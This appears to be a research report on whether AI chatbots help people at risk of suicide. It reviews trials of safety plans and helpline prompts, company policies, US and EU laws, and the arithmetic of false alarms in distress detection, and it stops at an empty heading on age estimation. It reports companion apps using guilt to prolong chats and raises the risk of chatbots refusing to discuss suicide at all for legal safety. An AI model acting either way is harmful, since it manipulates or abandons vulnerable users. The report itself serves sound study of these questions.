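Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Patients at five of the departments made a safety plan and then received follow-up phone calls, while patients at the other four received usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the patients with plans attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the others. The patients with plans were also about twice as likely to attend outpatient mental health care. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients or hospitals, and the phone calls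 may have caused part of the difference.

A randomised trial by Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) tested a similar plan with 97 US soldiers. An estimated 5% of those who made a plan attempted suicide within six months, compared with 19% of those who instead promised not to. These percentages come from eight attempts, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the trial is a reason not to rely on promises, which a chatbot can easily get from someone who wants to end the conversation.

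Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) combined six studies with 3,536 participants in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*. People with safety plans had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, but their suicidal thoughts did not decrease. A plan seems to help people get through the thoughts without acting on them. A chatbot company that judged success only by how people felt after a conversation could therefore miss this benefit.

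### What a helpline achieves

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they had called the US helpline. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers described the call more positively when they felt the counsellor had listened, worked through the problem with them and talked about their safety.

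These figures are probably too favourable. Counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to pass on their details, and only 437 of those callers (37%) gave interviews. They did not ask anyone who needed emergency services. The study had no comparison group, and callers cannot really know what they would have done without the call. In an earlier study that Gould and colleagues describe, callers felt less hopeless by the end of a call, but 43% had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks.

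Text conversations, which are more like chatbot use, get good but lower ratings. Two-thirds of suicidal people who used the helpline's online chat found it helpful, and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end.

In July 2022, the United States introduced 988 as the short number for its suicide and crisis line. Vishal Patel and colleagues compared suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 from then until the end of 2024 with the number expected from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths, compared with 39,901 expected. Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports that the researchers found no similar change in England and a smaller one among Americans over 65, who are less likely to use the service.

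Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it where they rose least. The difference suggests that the helpline saved lives. But the 10.6% gap in states with little extra use of the helpline suggests that much of the national decline had other causes, or that the projection was too high.

### How many people contact a helpline they are shown

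A crisis referral can help only if the person acts on it. In the Netherlands, about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website. Around 70% have severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. These people had already found the helpline's website, so an even smaller share of people might act on a number in a chatbot's reply. The share might also be larger, if they trust the chatbot.

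Search engines have shown helpline notices for more than a decade. Cheng and Yom-Tov studied suicide-related searches on Google and Bing in four places, two of which had notices only on Google. People who used a search engine with notices were no more or less likely to search for suicide methods, or for help, over the following weeks. The notices therefore seem harmless, but the researchers could not see phone calls. Someone who read the number and rang it would have looked the same as someone who ignored it. (One of the two researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing.)

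In slides for a 2023 talk, Schneider and O'Connor's *Connect with people you trust feature*, Google acknowledged that people might not feel ready to call when they see its helpline box.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more severe their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Most were already receiving care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, which a chatbot does not address by only suggesting that they talk to someone.

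### Trials of better prompts

Two randomised trials have tested whether a prompt to contact a crisis service works better if it addresses a person's reasons for not doing so. The first took place on Koko, an app where people help one another with stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services. A scripted bot then asked half the users how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% answered "very likely".

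The bot asked the rest what was stopping them. The most common answers were that they just wanted to chat (53%), did not want anyone to call the police (43%) or had thoughts too intense to share (31%). It replied to each reason with a few sentences. For example, it told people who were worried about a call to the police that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Only 41% of users answered this follow-up question. If no one who skipped it had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or 44 more people using a service for every 1,000 who got the extra messages.

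Nobody checked these reports, and there is reason to doubt them. About 41% of the users who said they were not in crisis at all also said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had hidden a real crisis. Others may have ticked yes without contacting anyone. One of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

The Dutch trial measured behaviour more directly. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they were unlikely to contact the helpline, and asked them all why. Half then read the standard advice, and half read a text about the reason they had given, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

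Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored text and 35.7% of the others chose the helpline, so the text made no detectable difference. It did raise people's estimates of how likely they were to contact the helpline later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The helpline is anonymous, so it is not known whether they contacted it.

The trials may have produced different results because one relied on participants' memory and the other counted clicks. They also addressed different reasons for not seeking help. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", although everyone in it had severe suicidal thoughts. Koko's researchers had found a similar belief among their users but left it out because they did not think a few sentences could change it.

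In the Dutch trial, about a third of both the intervention and control groups clicked through to the helpline, whereas fewer than one in ten of the site's usual visitors reach its contact page. Counting everyone who dropped out as refusing lowers the trial's share to about 22%. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, but the trial also asked everyone what was holding them back and gave them a clear choice at the end. Those two steps may have encouraged more people to click through than the carefully written texts did, and another trial could test them separately.

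Today's chatbots rarely take the first of those steps, asking what is stopping the user from getting help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with simulated users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and refused every referral. All the chatbots suggested outside help at first. After the refusals, only 2.0% of the replies that still urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

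Some chatbots kept repeating the referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it after an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. The chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In one scripted refusal, the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, which is close to the most common reason Koko's users gave. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

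### The claim that showing a helpline has little evidence behind it

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, argues that there are "little data" to show that displaying a crisis line is effective. He writes in *Chatbot Safety* that in the only study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called.

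The description fits the Koko trial, but some of the details are inaccurate. Only 21.8% of users in that trial said they were very likely to use a service. The Dutch trial also studied uptake and recorded clicks. Evidence suggests that publicity can lead people to call, too. After a week-long suicide prevention media campaign in Oregon in 2019, the helpline received 2,488 calls from the state in 30 days, compared with 2,283 expected, according to *Breaking the Silence Suicide Prevention Media Campaign in Oregon* (2024).

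Insel's main point still holds. A campaign that reaches a whole state for a week is very different from a banner that one person sees in a crisis. Both trials of prompts gave everyone the helpline's details and compared ways of presenting them, so neither tested whether displaying the number helps. Withholding it from a control group would be hard to defend. Other research is also scarce. Only three of the 24 studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, looked at messages sent to people whose posts or answers suggested they were at risk.

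This is a weak reason to remove helpline numbers, which take almost no effort to include and seem to do no harm, but a much stronger reason not to treat the number as a complete response. Insel would rather have chatbots connect people directly to a crisis service or to someone who books an appointment. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on warm handoffs, in which one human provider introduces the patient to another. These worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but the research does not show that people would accept an introduction from a chatbot.

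People who have used AI in a crisis describe a similar role for it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 53 first-hand accounts and interviews with 16 mental health experts. It concludes that a chatbot should make people more prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, while reducing the immediate danger. By that standard, someone who isn't ready to call a helpline tonight but has decided whom to tell tomorrow has made progress. Counting helpline calls would miss that progress.

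### What has been tested with an AI

Koko's trial comes closest to testing an AI that gives crisis referrals. Machine learning picked out the posts, but people had written the bot's messages in advance, and the bot could not answer questions or follow up on what someone told it. The table compares the main elements of suicide prevention. No published trial seems to have had a general-purpose chatbot deliver any of those elements to people at risk of suicide and measured their later behaviour.

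| Element | Best evidence from people | Evidence when an AI delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out methods | Strong: studies of news coverage in many countries | Tests of whether chatbots comply, but not of the effect on people |
| Stories of coping | Moderate: small effects in randomised trials | None found |
| Asking about suicide | Strong: randomised trials and several reviews | Koko's bot asked scripted questions, but the trial did not test their effect |
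| Safety planning | Moderate: fewer attempts in a handful of studies | None found for attempts or deaths |
| Showing a helpline | Weak: little sign of harm, effect on calls unknown | None that compares showing it with not showing it |
| Addressing reasons for not calling | Mixed: two trials of automated messages | One of those trials, with a scripted bot and unverified reports |
| Warm handoff | Some evidence from health care | None found |

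Trials of chatbots built for therapy do not fill these gaps. Varadarajan and colleagues note that such trials report fewer symptoms among people with mild to moderate problems, but tend to exclude anyone at acute risk. Researchers have good reasons to exclude them, but people at acute risk already use general-purpose chatbots every day, without the monitoring and clinical backup that a trial would provide.

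## What companies and laws now require

Companies and lawmakers have written rules on how chatbots should treat people in distress without waiting for trials. By late 2026, the largest AI companies had published rules on suicide, persuasion and emotional dependence, and several American states and the European Union had passed laws. The companies' rules cover influence in some detail, but outsiders have few ways to enforce them. The state laws carry penalties, but they mostly require a crisis referral and a reminder that the user is talking to a machine.

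### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version released on 29 October 2026, which OpenAI reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, human agency is the most closely related to persuasion. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should also approach questions objectively by default. A user or developer can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume that someone wants one just because they would probably like to hear it. So someone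 who plainly hopes to hear that a loan is a good idea should still get a fair comparison.

The longest new passage on influence in OpenAI's Model Spec covers choices that people may regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's example of a user who is about to send an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs.

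This is close to low-influence conduct. The model could tell the person who has not slept what the loan would cost by the end of the year and ask whether the decision could wait until morning. It could not refuse to compare interest rates on the assumption that the person would thank it later. The email is also a well-chosen example, since among the clearest cases of harm in Anthropic's records were those of people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

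Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, as human agency and harm minimisation do when a message might be about a bad week or about suicide. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity when it cut style guidance. The value of care remains and includes attending to people's circumstances and following professional norms.

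How much protection any of this gives depends on who can switch it off. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the previous Spec, and Mowshowitz reports that the order is essentially unchanged:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary, for instance by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions, from the business that builds the product.
4. User instructions.
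5. Guidelines, which context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted some swearing.

Suppose the person with the loan offer writes to the lender's own chatbot, which runs on an OpenAI model. The lender can tell the model to take a favourable view of its loans, because objectivity is only a default. But OpenAI has a fixed principle, kept in the 2026 version, that its models must not be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A salesperson and a debt adviser would probably disagree about where a favourable view becomes manipulation. OpenAI's commitment to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information applies only to its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it.

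On suicide, the October 2025 version told models not to encourage or enable self-harm. It told them to listen with empathy and give crisis resources when relevant, without changing the subject or trying to leave the conversation. It also introduced a rule that models should support people's ties with others and avoid language that could isolate them or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice.

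OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the company's standard by 65% to 80%, leaving 20% to 35% of the earlier failures. OpenAI has since replaced that model. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance, so the company can now measure dependence as well as crisis replies.

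### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains the principles the company added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. The company commits to putting teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It also promises to be clear about what teenagers can expect and to treat them neither as small children nor as adults. Models should take extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

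OpenAI tries to give adults as much choice as possible, but its rules for teenagers put safety ahead of choice. It has been introducing software that predicts a user's age. When the result is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage version and lets adults prove their age. This keeps some teenagers from getting the adult version, but it also restricts some adults. An adult in distress who does not want to show identification may find the chatbot more guarded than it needs to be.

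ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's 2025 guide to its safety features says that parents cannot read a teenager's conversations by default, but that the company may notify them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The company would then share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

An alert could reach a parent who had no idea anything was wrong, since many young people keep this use of chatbots to themselves. For the same reason, some may stop confiding in ChatGPT once they know about the alerts. An alert could also go to a parent who is the source of the distress. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it sends alerts by mistake or what happens after them.

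Adults get different treatment. In an August 2025 statement quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy, but might refer threats against other people.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. In November 2025, the group had given its worst rating to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as mental health support for teenagers. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the testers found that chatbots had improved on explicit crisis messages but kept missing warning signs that emerged gradually. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not neutral, but other researchers found the same weakness in simulated tests.

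### Claude's constitution and Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic published its equivalent document, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution explains at greater length what a good influence on someone's life would look like.

Anthropic says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's ability to reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, Anthropic says something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about. Under this test, Claude may mention in the loan case that missed payments could lead to eviction, if that is true, but it should not dwell on eviction to frighten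 the person into a decision.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, and Claude need not teach them. Emotional support needs more care, and Claude can give it while helping the person find other support in their life. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion.

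Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they cannot make it work against the people using it. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it should not manipulate them by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions. A lender could limit a Claude-based chatbot to questions about loans, but the chatbot would still have to respond if a borrower clearly said they wanted to die.

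Users can change some defaults as well. A person discussing a private struggle can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. This addresses the complaint that chatbots recommend a therapist to everyone who mentions a bad day. But Claude still has to judge whether there are signs of risk, which is also the difficulty with the message sent at one in the morning.

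Anthropic's separate safeguards include the classifier and crisis banner on its own app and a partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, a model from a few months earlier. On single messages that showed clear risk, both models scored above 97%. The company wrote and graded the test itself, but testing only single messages would have missed the older model's much weaker performance in longer conversations.

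Anthropic requires users of its own app to be at least 18. Under the company's constitution for Claude, the model should adapt its answers if there are signs that a user is younger, but should not assume someone's age from weak evidence.

### Where companies differ

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (June 2026) sorts companies' responses into six common types of intervention, ranging from crisis hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which directs a person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch. In the organisation's earlier primer, Saltz and Leibowicz found that most companies agreed on giving crisis resources. The main disagreement was whether the chatbot should do more.

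OpenAI's and Google's stated policies differed widely in early 2026. ChatGPT offered grounding exercises along with a helpline, while Google's policy was only to redirect people to crisis resources. But when Saltz and Leibowicz asked Gemini about self-harm without suicidal intent, it gave a long list of coping techniques as well as crisis services, much as ChatGPT did. In April 2026, Google also described protections against dependence among younger users, meant to stop Gemini from acting as their companion or using language that simulates intimacy.

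Meta has two sets of rules because it both runs a chatbot and releases models for others to build on. It prohibits outside developers from using its Llama models to promote suicide or self-harm, but does not require them to use its filters. In 2025, Meta said the AI in its own apps would not discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources. Kaveladze and colleagues argue against this kind of bare redirection. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

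Character.AI went further and ended open-ended conversations between its characters and users under 18 in November 2025. It first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over a few weeks so that the chats would not end abruptly. This fits Samaritans' warning about people who lose a chatbot they have become attached to, though a few weeks is a short time to replace one. The change does not cover adults, and the Character.AI personas that did so badly in Liao and colleagues' tests were still public in 2026.

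The other companies in the primer had published less. xAI classed self-harm as a critical harm and prohibited Grok from promoting it, but Grok reportedly gave crisis resources inconsistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no mention of suicide or self-harm in the terms of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Washington have each passed a law on companion chatbots. The table lists the main duties in each law as passed.

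| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol that includes crisis referrals | A protocol to detect risk and refer users to crisis services | A published protocol, which also covers eating disorders |
| Telling users it is an AI | Where a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours with a prompt to take a break | At the start and every three hours, for all users | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors |
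| Persuasion and dependence | No general rule | No general rule | For minors, measures against manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship |
| Enforcement | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | The attorney general and private lawsuits, under the state's consumer protection law |

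California's central duty is to maintain a "protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". New York asks operators to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". The two sound alike, but California starts from what the chatbot writes and New York from what the user writes. (In these laws, "operator" generally means whoever offers the chatbot to the public, so it includes a company such as OpenAI when it runs its own app.)

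California's definition of a "companion" chatbot extends beyond apps such as Replika. It covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it could include a general-purpose chatbot with a memory. New York's definition is narrower. The system must be designed to simulate a lasting relationship, and it must remember earlier conversations, keep up a dialogue about personal matters and ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt. An operator might therefore try to stay outside the New York law by telling its chatbot never to ask how someone feels. That would be a bad result, given the evidence that asking about suicide does no harm and may help.

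Both states exempt chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. So if the person with the loan offer types their last sentence into the lender's help window, neither law requires the lender's chatbot to respond to it. The person's only protection may be the rules of the company that made the underlying model.

California's extra duties towards minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. A company that estimates users' ages takes on more legal duties than one that avoids finding out, so a law meant to protect children gives companies a reason not to estimate ages.

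Of the three, only Washington deals directly with dependence. When users are minors, operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". These include excessive praise meant to create attachment, pretending to be lonely or hurt when the user wants to leave, and encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends. An early version of California's SB 243 would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

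In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a national law that would override many of them. The order exempts child-safety protections from that proposal, so New York's law, which protects users of all ages, seems more exposed than the parts of the California and Washington laws that concern minors.

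### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when a system is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so in practice, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers both the company that makes a system and the business that uses it. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

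In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who desperately need money. The loan offer at the start of this report could be such a case if AI had chosen the recipient because of their debts. The Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. It does not think loneliness counts, because anyone may experience it. A lonely person would have to rely on the same article's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques.

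The list of vulnerabilities does not match the experimental evidence very well. It includes hardship, although experiments have not shown that money worries make people easier to mislead, and omits sleep loss, for which the evidence is stronger. But the article does not depend on poor people being gullible, because a lender can exploit someone's lack of alternatives even if that person fully understands the terms.

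The article probably does not cover ordinary sycophancy. An authority would have to show that the chatbot took advantage of a listed vulnerability, changed the person's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that agrees with everyone does not single out a person who has just lost their job, but it causes them the same harm as one that does. Separate transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The rules do not require repeated reminders.

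In early 2026, it was unclear which chatbots the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 covered. The act requires services within its scope to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for services where users share content with one another. Samaritans point out that a conversation with ChatGPT may involve neither searching nor sharing, and that a small companion app may have no search function. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that officials believed the act did not cover every chatbot. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Samaritans had asked the regulator, Ofcom, to monitor dependence on chatbots as well.

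### Duties with weak evidence behind them

Partnership on AI warns that legal mandates in different places may contradict one another or lack evidence. Timed reminders are an example of both. A company would have to remind an adult in New York every three hours, a 15-year-old in Washington every hour, and an adult in California only if they might mistake the chatbot for a person.

No trial appears to have tested whether such reminders make distressed people safer. Most users already know that ChatGPT is a machine, and knowing this does not make them immune to persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments were about as persuasive with a label correctly naming AI as the author as with no label. The study tested a single written message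 rather than a relationship, but disclosure might have been expected to reduce this sort of influence.

Reminders could even do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that lonely people may find it painful to be told repeatedly that their source of comfort is not a person. They also suggest that people may confide more in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. They draw on related research and did not test the laws themselves. The closest evidence in favor of reminders comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which children felt less close to the "transparent" chatbot, though its plainer tone may explain this.

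The timing is also crude. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night for a year would never see a three-hour reminder, while someone who stays up through a crisis could see one just after admitting that they want to die. There is still a reasonable case for telling people that they are talking to an AI, whatever effect it has, but one clear notice at the start would be enough.

From July 2027, California will require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. The figure will not show how many people at risk the chatbots missed or whether anyone contacted a service. A company with an oversensitive detector will report more referrals than a company with an accurate one. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Partnership on AI notes that risk assessments are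 poor at predicting what people will do.

California's phrase about preventing suicide "content" could also be read too broadly. The legislature presumably meant encouragement and information about methods, but a cautious lawyer might tell a company to keep its chatbot off the subject altogether. The chatbot would then not ask a direct question about suicide or help someone write down whom to call. A court would probably not punish a company for allowing either, but companies may still choose refusal because it is easier to defend.

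Washington's rule on manipulation has better, though indirect, support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with adults, these tactics kept people chatting longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers did not study minors, the only people the Washington rule protects.

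## Detecting distress and age

Many of the rules for people at risk or under 18 depend on a chatbot recognising them, usually from only their words and a little account data. Systems can detect plain statements of suicidal intent fairly well, but such statements are so rare that most alerts may still be wrong. Age estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and no published method seems able to identify which users are easy to persuade.

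### What a system can observe

Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five levels of information: one message, a whole conversation, several conversations, the account, and signals from outside the product. Each could change how a system interprets the message about the loan. The remark about wanting this to be over sounds more dangerous if the person wrote ten minutes earlier that their family would be better off without them. Past chats might show that the person had a suicidal crisis in the spring, or that they always write this way when tired. The account may include their stated age and usual hours of use.

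Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations on Claude's own app for possible suicidal thoughts. Anthropic says it also looks for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the crisis banner too. The company would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and it has no consequences for their account.

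Claude also interprets the conversation itself and, unlike the classifier, can ask what a person means. In Anthropic's tests, its models refused fewer than one in a thousand clearly harmless requests about suicide, such as questions about prevention research. We can infer little from this about how they would handle a less clear message, like the one about the loan.

OpenAI has extended detection across separate conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT consults them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%, but OpenAI did not give the rates before and after,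 so the improvement is hard to interpret. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make a later, harmless message look alarming.

More context does not help if the system misreads it. Mpathic tested models on both suicide and eating disorders, and Axios reports that all six models did worse on eating disorders, where people may present a warning sign as discipline or a fitness goal. Mpathic sells AI companies advice on such conversations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

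### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Then 1,500 people are at risk and 998,500 are not. A detector that catches 90% of the people at risk finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also flags 1% of everyone else, it raises 9,985 false alarms. About 12% of its 11,335 alerts are correct.

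The detector is wrong about just one in a hundred people who are not at risk, but there are more than 600 of them for every person who is. Reducing false alarms therefore makes a large difference:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the detector finds | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
| People it wrongly flags | 9,985 | About 999 |
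| Share of alerts that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

Developers usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs, but this misses more people at risk. If the stricter detector caught 60% of those at risk, it would miss 600 people instead of 150, and slightly more than half of its alerts would be wrong.

The share of correct alerts also depends on the unit the detector classifies. If it classified single messages, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct at OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages.

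False alarms also add up over time. If people who were never at risk each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every week, about 41% of them would have at least one in a year. In reality, many of the false alarms would probably come from the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and the recently bereaved.

### Gentle and drastic responses

A gentle response, such as asking users how they are, is easy to defend when 12% of those asked are at risk. For each person at risk, the chatbot also asks about seven others who did not need the question, but being asked does them little harm.

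The answers also work as a second test. Suppose that 80% of the people at risk admit to suicidal thoughts when asked, and 2% of the others say yes by mistake or as a joke. The chatbot would then identify 1,080 people correctly and about 200 wrongly, so 84% of the people it identified would be at risk. These percentages are invented, and people who fear the consequences may deny having suicidal thoughts, but asking is an easy way to improve on a poor alert.

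Sending the police on the first alert would be much harder to justify. About seven of every eight visits would go to people who did not need one, and even with the better detector, more than four in ten would. Saltz and Leibowicz add that such visits can be dangerous for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. If users expected a chatbot to call the police, some would stop telling it the truth, and it would detect fewer people at risk.

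OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name one person, such as a parent or friend, whom the company may alert. That person must accept the role. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, and any alert leaves out what the user wrote.

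Consent, warning and review all make a false alarm less harmful, but human review is hard to extend to every user. With 900 million weekly users, the better detector in the example would produce about 2.1 million alerts a week. To have people check them all, a company would need a very large staff or a much stricter detector.

### Predicting what someone will do

A correct alert shows that someone has expressed suicidal intent, but not whether they will act on it, which even clinicians with full medical records predict poorly. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms had classed more than half of those who later died by suicide as low risk. About 6% of the people they classed as high risk died by suicide.

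Those studies mostly involved patients, among whom suicide is more common than in the general population. For the general public, Spittal and colleagues calculate that only about one in a thousand people flagged by an algorithm would die by suicide within a year. The algorithms did no better than older questionnaires, which many clinical guidelines advise against using to decide who gets treatment. The studies were also of poor quality, with only three of the 53 at low risk of bias.

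Results for younger people are similar. In *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, models that predicted self-injury without suicidal intent caught 51% of cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the other adolescents.

A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it can respond to what a person is writing now. But it should not treat a low risk score as evidence that someone is safe. A chatbot that took less care with everyone a prediction algorithm classed as low risk would take less care with most of the people who later died.

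### Estimating age

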